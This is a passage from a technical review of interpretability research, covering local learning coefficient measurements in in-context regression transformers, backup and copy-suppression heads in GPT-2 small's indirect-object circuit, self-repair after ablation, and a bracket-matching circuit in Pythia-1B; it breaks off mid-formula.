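A network that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero, because the coefficients average zero. By step 40,000 the network had learned to use the examples, and the loss had completed 94% of its total decline. Over the next 280,000 steps the loss fell by 0.12, while the LLC lost a third of what it had gained. The mismatch is greatest between steps 126,000 and 320,000, where the LLC fell by 44.1 and the loss by 0.05, less than 2% of its total decline. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC adds information mainly about the later part of training.

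### The collapse of the layer-normalisation weights

Transformers usually apply layer normalisation to the numbers entering each block, which standardises them, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In this network, it handles 64 numbers, or dimensions, at each position. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, a large fraction of the 64 weights in the final layer normalisation went to zero, as did many of the output weights that turn those dimensions into a prediction, so the prediction came to depend on a handful of dimensions. After step 126,000, weights in earlier layer normalisations also went to zero, most noticeably in the one before the first attention heads.

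A collapse like this can lower the LLC. If the layer-normalisation weight and bias for a dimension are both zero, the network multiplies the matching output weight by zero, so that weight can take any value without changing the prediction. If all 64 output weights became free, the LLC would fall by 1/2 for each, or 32 in all, but the measured fall over the two stages was 56.4. If these figures are accurate, the final layer's output weights can't account for the whole decline. The collapse in earlier layers may explain some of the rest. Some attention heads had also settled on fixed positions regardless of the prompt, which can free further weights.

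Hoogland and colleagues only conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall. Their argument requires weights that are exactly zero, but real weights only come close, and they accept that they may have missed other causes. They also have no theory of why the collapse happens. In Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition networks, weight decay seemed to drive the move to a simpler solution, but this network had no weight decay. The Bayesian preference for simpler solutions does not explain the collapse either, because a Bayesian learner would not be expected to settle on the more complex solution first and move later.

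Over these stages, the network's predictions kept improving slightly on ordinary prompts but got worse on prompts whose inputs were more than about three times the usual scale. Such inputs are so rare in training that they barely affect the mean loss. A plot of the loss on large inputs would have shown the decline, but someone would have had to think of testing them first.

### How reliable the LLC curve is

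Each LLC estimate averages ten sampling runs, whose results vary widely, but the averages are steadier. When the researchers repeated the estimates with different random noise, the standard deviation was 4.2, averaged over training, so the difference between two independent estimates would have a standard error of about 6. The fall of 44.1 is more than seven times that error, the fall of 12.3 is about twice it, and the final rise of 3.56 could be noise. In practice the researchers reused the same noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve and probably makes differences between checkpoints more reliable than this calculation suggests. Five training runs from different starting points also went through the same five stages with little variation.

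The exact boundaries are less certain than the fall itself because they depend on how far apart the checkpoints are, how strongly the researchers smooth the curve, whether they measure its slope against steps or the logarithm of steps, and how small a slope they count as a plateau.

Hoogland and colleagues also tested a standard measure of the loss's curvature, which detected only one of the four boundaries. From about step 120,000 the curvature rose while the LLC continued to fall, much as Cullen and colleagues found in modular addition after their networks had generalised. The steepest directions dominate the curvature measure, while the LLC is more sensitive to directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat. A collapse that leaves many weights free should therefore affect the LLC more.

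### A general solution that gives way to a fitted one

Every training prompt for the regression network above had new coefficients. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead drew the coefficients from a fixed list. They varied the list's length from one set of coefficients to 32,768, and trained another network on an unlimited supply. Each network had 2.65 million parameters and trained for 150,000 steps on prompts of 16 examples with eight inputs each.

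A network can solve these problems by two procedures. Ridge regression looks for coefficients that fit the examples in the prompt, with a penalty for large ones, and it works equally well on tasks that are not on the list. The alternative is to memorise the list and check which of its tasks fit the examples. The network then predicts with an average of the listed tasks, giving each one a weight of

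exp(−E / 2σ²)

where E is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ², the variance of the noise, is 0.125. If one task has an error of 0.25 and another has an error of 1.25, the weights are e⁻¹ and e⁻⁵, so the better-fitting task gets 98% of the total. With a short list, a few examples are enough to identify the task. Ridge regression has to estimate eight coefficients from the same few examples, so it does worse on the training tasks. With many examples the two procedures agree. The fitted procedure has the lowest achievable loss on training prompts for any finite list, but it fails on tasks that are not on the list.

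Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the fitted procedure, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, a pattern Carroll and colleagues call "transient ridge". Their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as they specialised. It was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks, step 9,200 with 64 and step 14,700 with 128.

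They also found signs of the detour without specifying either procedure. They recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts at about 2,200 checkpoints and ran principal component analysis on all the predictions together. The second component followed the difference between ridge regression and the fitted procedure. The paths of the networks with intermediate lists bent towards ridge regression before turning away. However, such analysis produces turning points even for a random walk, so the researchers trust the bend only because it coincides with the minimum of the loss on new tasks. Without those tasks, there would have been much less reason to trust it.

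### The trade between loss and complexity

To explain the detour, Carroll and colleagues use the free-energy rule that Cullen and colleagues applied to grokking, where n is the number of training examples. Write L_r and λ_r for the loss and LLC of ridge regression, and L_f and λ_f for those of the fitted procedure. If the fitted procedure has the lower loss and the higher LLC, a Bayesian learner prefers ridge regression as long as

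(λ_f − λ_r) · log n > (L_r − L_f) · n

The right-hand side grows faster with n, so the preference eventually reverses. In an invented example where the LLCs differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01, the learner switches to the fitted procedure after about 54,500 examples. If the losses differ by only 0.001, it switches after about 670,000.

The length of the task list affects both sides of this inequality. A longer list brings the losses of the two procedures closer together, and it should also make the fitted procedure more complex, because there is more to memorise. This gives three cases:

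| Length of the list | Loss of the fitted procedure | Expected LLC of the fitted procedure | What the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (up to about 4 tasks) | Much lower than ridge | Lower than ridge | Went directly to the fitted procedure |
| Intermediate (16 to 128) | Lower | Higher | Approached ridge, then switched |
| Long (362 or more) | Slightly lower | Much higher | Went to ridge and stayed |

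Measurements on the finished networks partly support the explanation. The gap in loss shrank as the list grew. The LLC of the networks that had learned the fitted procedure rose with the length of the list, and it passed the LLC of ridge regression at about the lengths where the detour first appeared. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that these networks may have learned only an incomplete version of the fitted procedure. For long lists, no network learned the fitted procedure, so the researchers could not measure it.

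The estimates also had not settled by the end of sampling for the networks with the shortest lists, which matter most to the comparison because they supply the low end of the LLC curve for the fitted procedure. A standard convergence test indicated that most sampling runs were far from settled. Carroll and colleagues disregarded the test as too sensitive, because early and late parts of the runs differed by less than 1% at 16 of the 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22.

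The largest difficulty is that the theory predicts an eventual switch for every finite list of tasks, while networks trained on 362 or more tasks kept using ridge regression throughout training. These networks may be too small to memorise so many tasks, or may lose the ability to change after some point in training. Networks trained by gradient descent may also not follow the Bayesian rule. The trade gives a qualitative account of why a general solution can appear first and then disappear, but nobody can yet use it to predict when a given network will switch.

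### Two changes in a single number

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout each run. For some networks with shorter intermediate lists, the LLC spiked at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as expected if a more complex solution was replacing ridge regression. With longer lists the spike was smaller or absent, even though the loss on new tasks showed that these networks made the same switch.

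The likely reason is that the LLC declined in every network, including those that never left ridge regression. In the runs without a clear spike, the switch came near or during this decline. The researchers suspect that the decline reflects the same weight collapse that Hoogland and colleagues found. The learning rate never decreased in these runs, so the LLC can fall without a decrease in the learning rate.

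If this reading is correct, the LLC of a whole network, like the mean loss, can hide changes that cancel, such as a simplification in one part of the network and a new, more complex mechanism in another. Estimating the LLC for each component, as Wang and colleagues did for attention heads, might separate the two.

### Features that appear late in language models

Regression networks are tiny, so it matters whether larger language models also reorganise after their performance levels off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied this in *Crosscoding Through Time*, using three models of about a billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) whose developers had published training checkpoints.

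The researchers used crosscoders, which extend the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, because separate dictionaries would be hard to compare. Each feature has its own vector for each checkpoint, and the length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present there. The researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on middle-layer activations over 400 million tokens of each model's own training data.

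They chose checkpoints by tracking the models' accuracy on subject-verb agreement (choosing "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks") and the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable until training ended at 286 billion. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations continued to change until 3 trillion. BLOOM's accuracy levelled off after 55 billion tokens, and its activations changed subtly until 341 billion.

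Bayazit and colleagues measured how much each feature mattered for agreement by estimating how far the model's preference for the correct word would drop if they removed it. They calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia, a feature that responds to prepositions had 99% of its effect at the final checkpoint and 1% at 4 billion tokens. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had 82% of its effect at the end. Another, for compound nouns in scientific writing, had its whole effect at 4 billion tokens and none at the end. A feature for the letters "man" mattered at 1 billion tokens and at the end but hardly at all in between. So the model chose the right verb with partly different features at two checkpoints where its accuracy was about the same.

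This resembles the late changes in the regression networks, but it is weaker evidence that the loss misses such changes. Accuracy had levelled off on one kind of grammar, while the mean loss, which covers all text, could still have been falling. The late features might have formed because they lower the loss on text unrelated to agreement, or they might belong to circuits that already existed and kept growing. The examples also come from the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint, so they don't show what proportion of the dictionary changed.

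The crosscoder's reconstruction errors limit how small a change it can reveal. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's version usually raised the loss by up to 0.2. In the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, the loss fell by only 0.18 over the whole stage in which the first half of the induction circuit formed. The errors could therefore hide a mechanism with an effect of that size.

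Crosscoders also involve a tradeoff between coverage and interpretability. Comparing vector lengths across checkpoints doesn't require choosing a task, and it covers every feature in the dictionary. But Bayazit and colleagues found it hard to isolate the features that mattered for a behaviour this way, and they got more meaningful ones by measuring effects on agreement, a task they had chosen in advance. They see their method, which follows the activations, as complementary to POLCA, which follows the loss.

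### Verdict for in-context regression

In Hoogland and colleagues' network, the first two stage boundaries were visible in the mean loss, but the long collapse that followed was barely visible. In the networks that switched away from ridge regression, the switch was clear in the loss on new tasks, but only because the researchers knew to test tasks outside the training list. The loss on the training tasks should fall as a network specialises, but by less when the list is longer.

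Nobody seems to have clustered per-token loss curves in this setting. Curves for each position in the prompt would probably help reveal the switch between the two procedures, which differ mainly on the early examples. Carroll and colleagues found that the third, fourth and fifth positions contributed most to the component that separated the procedures. The curves are less likely to reveal the collapse, since weights can become free without changing any prediction, though the slight improvement in the loss over those steps means that some predictions did change.

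This is the LLC's best result, and it is evidence in favour of geometric signals. In five training runs, the LLC fell by far more than its sampling error while the loss was almost flat, and computing it required no prior idea of what would change. The researchers still had to search the weights to find the collapse, and they have not shown that it caused the fall. In some networks, the switch was also not clear in the LLC, even though the loss on new tasks shows that it happened.

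Susceptibilities have not been tested on regression. If a layer-normalisation weight and its matching output weight are both zero, disturbing either one alone changes no prediction, as at the end point of the two-weight example from Lau and colleagues. The susceptibilities of a collapsing layer normalisation should therefore weaken as training continues, which would show where in the network the change happens. The LLC of the whole network can't show this. To study the switch away from ridge regression, a researcher could compute susceptibilities on training prompts alone and check whether they change at the step where the loss on new tasks begins to rise.

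## Backup and opposing heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit

A regression network's LLC can stay level while one part of the network becomes simpler and another more complex. Components of a trained language model can similarly mask each other's effects. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Some of these heads take over when researchers remove the heads that normally do a job, and others make the answer favoured by the rest of the model less likely.

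### The circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". One way to find it is to list the names so far, drop the name that occurs twice and output the remaining name.

"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 indirect-object sentences, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model gave the right name a probability of 49% on average and spread most of the rest over other words.

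To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced the signal that a head sends to one destination with its signal on a sentence containing three unrelated names, then measured how far the margin fell. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Other heads, in later layers, pass this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Here 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

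### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. They traced the output back again and found eight other heads that now supplied the right name. They called these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like weak name movers. Two attended equally to both names, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

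Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). Ablating the three name movers changed the margin by 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects, so adding up single-head ablations would underestimate their combined effect.

Good performance doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer. Its margin was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the margin of their full circuit was 0.46 below it. Yet the smaller circuit was a much less accurate guide to how the model would behave when they removed further heads. Even the full circuit failed their hardest test, a search for the most revealing sets of heads to remove. In some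 cases the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the margin in the intact model. They attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong answer has a high loss.

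*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head does this whenever the model is about to repeat a word from the context, a behaviour the paper calls copy suppression.

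Part of the evidence for this account comes from the weights alone. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes the head lower that token's logit more than almost any other token's. On real text, deleting everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The rest of the effect is unexplained, as is exactly when and how strongly the head acts.

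On general web text, the head lowers the mean loss. Half of that benefit comes from the 5% of completions on which the head has the most effect, and 80% of the completions sampled from that group fit the copy-suppression pattern. In the name task, unusually, the repeated word is the right answer, so the same behaviour does harm. Someone who studied only that task would conclude that the head makes the model worse.

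Copy suppression also explains part of the recovery after ablation. The two kinds of head respond to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Head | While the name movers copy "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" and lowers her logit | Attends less to her, so it lowers her logit less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary", so it adds little to her logit | Attends more to her, so it raises her logit more |

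Both responses restore the margin. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the recovery to the two negative heads, but they understand the backup heads less well. A negative head responds partly to the direction in the model's internal state that encodes a prediction of "Mary". When the researchers removed that direction from the name movers' signal to the backup heads, most of the backup heads hardly changed, so something else in the signal controls them.

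Opposing head 11.10 also acts as a backup for opposing head 10.7. When 10.7 suppresses a word, the model no longer predicts it strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress. Ablating 10.7 therefore often makes 11.10 suppress more.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the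 most probable token, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of ablating individual heads on general text. They distinguished a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token, from the change in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the Pile. It was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

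Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from the layer normalisation just before the output, and doesn't require another component to take over the head's role. Removing a head usually makes the model's internal state smaller, so the normalisation shrinks the remaining contributions less. In an invented example, the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and ablating the head raises the scale of everything by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

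Individual MLP neurons account for another part of the repair. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of the repair on any one token, but which neurons did so varied between tokens. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair.

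Rushing and Nanda note anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups. Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to recover a circuit made up of these types of heads in a small language model, and that circuit may have been unusually free of self-repair.

### Whether the compensation exists before the damage

A backup might switch on only after ablation, or it might have been opposing the removed component all along. A signal computed on the intact model is more likely to detect the second kind, because the opposition is already active.

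Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the opposition is there from the start. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They gradually moved the activation of these core neurons from its value on a true statement towards its value on a matching false one, rather than deleting the neurons, and at each point measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict.

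They call the position along this path the dose, λ. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 when the researchers have swapped its value for the opposite one. The contribution E of a later unit roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that does not depend on the core neuron. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit lowers the verdict margin by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 at dose 0. Someone who tested only the deletion would see a rise of 3 and could describe it as repair. If the unit were a backup that switched on only after serious damage, its contribution would stay flat at first and then rise as the dose fell. Of the 81 units that the core neurons could reach, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The line also predicted contributions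 at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had held back, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven opposed the name movers.

There is good evidence that much self-repair works this way. But the true-or-false test covers only one kind of question, and the researchers chose the later units for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues also cite Oskin's survey of 18 models, in which the total contribution against the predicted token was a median of seven times the total for it.

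Gong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a network can contain a perfectly dormant backup that is indistinguishable, in the intact model, from a component that does nothing. Both have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same effect when ablated alone. They differ only after the main component is removed. The method therefore ablates each head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows.

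On GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a backup head above a head that is not a backup 94% of the time. The best score from the intact model did so 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The backups therefore show some activity in the intact model, but they are hard to find without removing the name movers first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking found the backups no better than chance.

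*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a related experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Copy suppression weakened with each removal and had almost disappeared by the tenth, while the backup response grew. Cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, but the copy-suppression heads did respond to such a cut. This agrees with McDougall and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of head react to different parts of the signal.

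### Two worked examples

Two hypothetical models, each with two components, show what the four signals can and can't detect. Each model chooses between two answers. The logit is the first answer's score, and the second answer's score is fixed at zero.

In the redundancy example, the first answer is always right, and the logit is min(6, a + b), where a and b are the outputs of the two components and both equal 6. In the cancellation example, each answer is right half the time and nothing in the context indicates which, so the best logit is 0. The logit is a − b, and both outputs equal 5.

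| Removed | Redundancy: logit | Redundancy: mean loss | Cancellation: logit | Cancellation: mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Only b | 6 | 0.0025 | 5 | 2.507 |
| Both a and b | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

Ablating b alone reveals the cancellation but not the redundancy. Joint ablation reveals the redundancy but would miss the cancellation.

#### Redundancy

With a + b at 12, the total has to fall by more than 6 before the logit changes. Small disturbances therefore don't change the loss, even if they affect both components at once. The LLC, the LLC of each component, and every susceptibility are all 0. The loss curve depends on the order in which the components form. If a grows to 6 first, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.0025. When b then grows from 0 to 6, the loss stays at 0.0025 on every token, so no loss curve shows the second component forming.

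Removing a before measuring helps only a little. The logit is then min(6, b), and a disturbance that lowers b from 6 to 5 raises the loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0067, because the model is still nearly certain of the answer. Larger disturbances would work better, but they start to resemble ablation.

GPT-2 small is less extreme. It gives "Mary" a probability of only 49% on average, so its loss still responds to small changes in that token's logit, and removing the name movers reduces the margin. Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads also copy names on general text in the intact model, and Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select perfectly redundant parts. Components are more likely to look redundant on one narrow task than on all the data. A backup head's weights should therefore have a nonzero LLC on the full training distribution, but that would not identify the head as a backup.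 The redundant heads in Pythia-1B's first layer raise the same problem for bracket matching.

#### Cancellation

If a and b grow together from 0 to 5 during training, the logit stays at 0 and the loss stays at 0.693 on every token, so every loss curve is flat. The excess loss near the trained weights is about (a − b)²/8, which depends only on the difference between the components, not their sum, so the LLC is 1/2 at every step. But removing b would change nothing at the start, while at the end it shifts the logit by 5.

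Signals based on small disturbances cannot detect this growth, because the predictions depend only on a − b. Adding 5 to both outputs changes neither the loss nor its response to any further disturbance, so the susceptibilities stay the same. They are zero for a symmetric distribution of disturbances, because moving a up or down by the same amount raises the mean loss equally.

In a real network, a component's output usually depends on products of weights, so the same small change to one weight affects a strong component's output more than a weak one's. An LLC or susceptibility estimate made with fixed-size perturbations could therefore change as the two components grow. Nobody seems to have tested how large this effect is.

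It is also unclear why training would produce exact cancellation. When a equals b, the gradient is zero along both directions, and weight decay would shrink both components. More plausibly, each component helps on different text. Copying heads help when a word repeats and copy suppression helps when it doesn't, so they partly cancel on some tokens and not on others. McDougall and colleagues suggest checking whether the suppressing heads form at the same time as the copying heads, but they leave that test and the question of why such heads form to later work. Calibration may be one reason they form, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall.

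### What the sign of a susceptibility adds

Of the four signals, only susceptibilities have a sign that researchers interpret as support or opposition. Baker and colleagues interpret a positive value as suppression, so susceptibilities may be able to identify a head such as 10.7. Damaging this head raises the mean loss on general text. It should also make "Mary" more probable in the name task, and together these effects would give a positive susceptibility.

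The same reading could miss what the head does on most other text. The probe tokens in Baker and colleagues' experiments are the words that actually come next. In "All's fair in love and war", that word is "war", and damaging head 10.7 makes it less probable. The susceptibility would then be negative, which they would call expression, even though the head works by lowering the probability of "love". An analyst would see a head that supports many unrelated words and opposes words that repeat earlier ones, which is a useful lead, but would still have to work out that both effects reflect a single behaviour. Both readings also assume that disturbances that raise the mean loss tend to weaken the head. If strengthening the head raises the loss as much as weakening it, the effects can average to zero, as in the cancellation example.

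In a preliminary investigation, Baker and colleagues found no simple relation between susceptibilities and suppression neurons, which other researchers had identified by their direct effect on logits. They also found that the same token can have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another, as one would expect if suppression depends on what the rest of the model is predicting. Susceptibilities may still reveal opposition, but so far there is no evidence that they identify the known opposing components.

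### The objection that ablation creates the effect

A backup that appears only after ablation is arguably not a mechanism the model uses, so loss-based signals do not fail by missing it. Rushing and Nanda provide the best support for this argument. An ablated model can enter internal states that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it to handle. They first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, then found that part of the effect was a by-product of layer normalisation. They recommend either holding the normalisation fixed or avoiding ablations that set a head's output to zero, which change the size of the internal state most.

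Ahmad and colleagues also note that replacing an activation with zero or an average changes it by a different amount on every prompt, so two studies that both "remove" a component may have done quite different things to it. To check whether rescaling explains the name movers' backups, Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation. The backups became easier to find, which suggests that rescaling is not the explanation.

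The objection is strongest against completely dormant backups, but there is little evidence that real models contain them. It is much weaker against opposing heads. Head 10.7 lowers the loss on ordinary text without any ablation, and the units that Ahmad and colleagues studied opposed the verdict in the intact model. Most of their evidence also comes from interpolating between the model's activations on two real statements, which is a milder intervention than deletion. A method that missed these components would therefore miss part of how the model normally operates.

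Even dormant backups matter to someone who wants to change a model, because removing the name movers would not stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences correctly.

### Verdict for the indirect-object circuit

Nobody seems to have tracked the mean loss while this circuit formed, and OpenAI did not publish GPT-2 small's training checkpoints. Copy suppression lowers the mean loss, so the loss should have dropped somewhat as it developed. But head 10.7 is one of 144 heads and half its benefit comes from 5% of completions, so the drop would be hard to separate from other improvements. In the worked examples, by contrast, the mean loss stays flat while a second redundant component or a cancelling pair forms.

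Per-token loss curves are also untested here. They should reveal copy suppression better than the mean loss does, because the loss should fall where the model would otherwise wrongly repeat an earlier word and rise slightly where the repetition is right. But each curve records only the net effect on its token, so it could not show two heads opposing each other. Researchers could test this directly on replicas of GPT-2 with saved checkpoints.

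Apparently no one has measured the LLC on this circuit. In theory, it cannot detect exact redundancy or a pair of components that grow together and cancel. The backup and opposing heads in a real model are useful on other text, so their component LLCs should not be zero. Those values could suggest that a head matters, but they would not show whether it supports the answer, opposes it or substitutes for another head.

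The only direct evidence on susceptibilities comes from Baker and colleagues, who found no simple link with suppression neurons and did not study this circuit. The sign of a susceptibility gives some reason to hope that the method would detect copy suppression. A good experiment would compute susceptibilities for the name movers, the two negative heads and the eight backups, on both name sentences and general text, then repeat the measurement after ablating the name movers. If the backups stood out only after the ablation, researchers would need to know which heads to ablate before the method could find the backups. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, so trying them all would be impractical, and choosing the right set requires the kind of prior knowledge that task-agnostic methods are meant to avoid.

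## Bracket matching in Pythia-1B, where local geometry meets a known circuit

Without GPT-2 small's training checkpoints, nobody can follow the LLC while its name circuit forms. Tracking the LLC alongside a circuit's formation requires a model with public checkpoints and a circuit established without using the loss geometry. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, did this for Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public checkpoints. They intervened on the model to find the components that match brackets, then measured how strongly its predictions depend on the weights of each of its 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP layers) at every checkpoint.

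### The bracket task

In a correctly nested string, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, "( [ ] {" is completed by "}" and then ")". A program can solve this with a stack, a list that gains an entry at every opening bracket and loses its last entry at every closing one. The last entry determines which closing bracket is correct. The stack also gives intermediate quantities, such as the current depth, exact values at each position, so researchers can check whether a network represents them.

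The main test set has 128 strings of 128 tokens, with four types of bracket nested up to 16 deep. Ji and colleagues scored the model only at the 5,475 positions where a closing bracket comes next. At the end of training, the model's most probable token was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of them. Opening brackets made up 77% of its errors, but they are legal at 89% of the scored positions. Among the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time. It therefore matches brackets fairly well, and much of its error comes from predicting an opening bracket where one is legal. They also measured a margin similar to the one in the name task, the logit of the right closing bracket minus the logit of a randomly chosen wrong one.

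### A circuit of 26 components

To find candidates, the researchers ablated each component in turn. They then took an ablated model and restored components one at a time until it regained 80% of the margin. Using attention patterns, tests of the connections between components, and linear probes, which try to read a quantity out of the model's internal state, they assigned roles to 26 components:

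| Step | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP layer and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLP layers of layers 1 to 5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read which bracket type must close next | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | The MLP layer of layer 11 |
| Adjust the final prediction | The MLP layers of layers 13 to 15 |

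The best evidence for these roles comes from deleting specific information from the components' outputs. Ji and colleagues fitted 24 directions in the model's internal state that encode which bracket type occupies each place in the stack. Deleting them from the eight components that update the stack lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Three other directions distinguish the four closing brackets. Deleting those from 15 components that write the answer lowered accuracy to 39.3%.

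The last three MLP layers oppose the answer, as the negative heads do in GPT-2 small. Deleting the answer directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

Which components belong to the circuit is less certain than what roles they play. The analysis lists eleven reading heads for the test of the answer directions, and seven of them are not among the 26 components. The roles also changed during training. On strings with two bracket types, ablating head 4 of layer 7 cut the margin by 0.28 at step 1,000 but slightly raised it by the end, when head 2 of that layer was contributing. The label "circuit component" is therefore fixed even though the components did not all matter at the same time, which complicates any comparison between the 26 and the other 118.

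### Measuring geometry without a loss curve

The usual LLC estimate measures how much the loss rises when the weights change. Ji and colleagues instead measured how far the predictions move from those of the undisturbed checkpoint. Write p for the checkpoint's probabilities and p_u for those after a disturbance u to the weights of component c. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the scored positions:

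K_c(u) = average of Σ_y p(y|x) · log( p(y|x) / p_u(y|x) )

If a checkpoint assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two brackets and the disturbance makes both 0.5, the divergence is 0.02, which is the largest average divergence the researchers allowed. They also limited the changes in loss and accuracy, so that every disturbance stayed in a region where the model makes nearly the same predictions.

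The divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum, as the theory behind the LLC requires. But the divergence doesn't measure whether the predictions are right, so a component that pushes the model towards the wrong bracket scores as highly as one that pushes equally hard towards the right one.

For small disturbances, the divergence is a sum of parabolas:

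K_c(u) ≈ ½ Σ_i μ_i u_i²

The μ_i are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, and each is the curvature along one weight direction. Their sum is the Fisher trace, or total curvature, and Ji and colleagues use half of it, A_c = ½ Σ μ_i, as their measure. A random disturbance of typical size r in every direction raises the divergence by r²A_c on average. For example, with two directions of curvature 3 and 1, A_c is 2, and a disturbance of size 0.05 raises the divergence by 0.005 on average.

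The same curvatures also determine the LLC estimate:

q = ½ Σ_i m_i / (1 + m_i), where m_i = τr²μ_i

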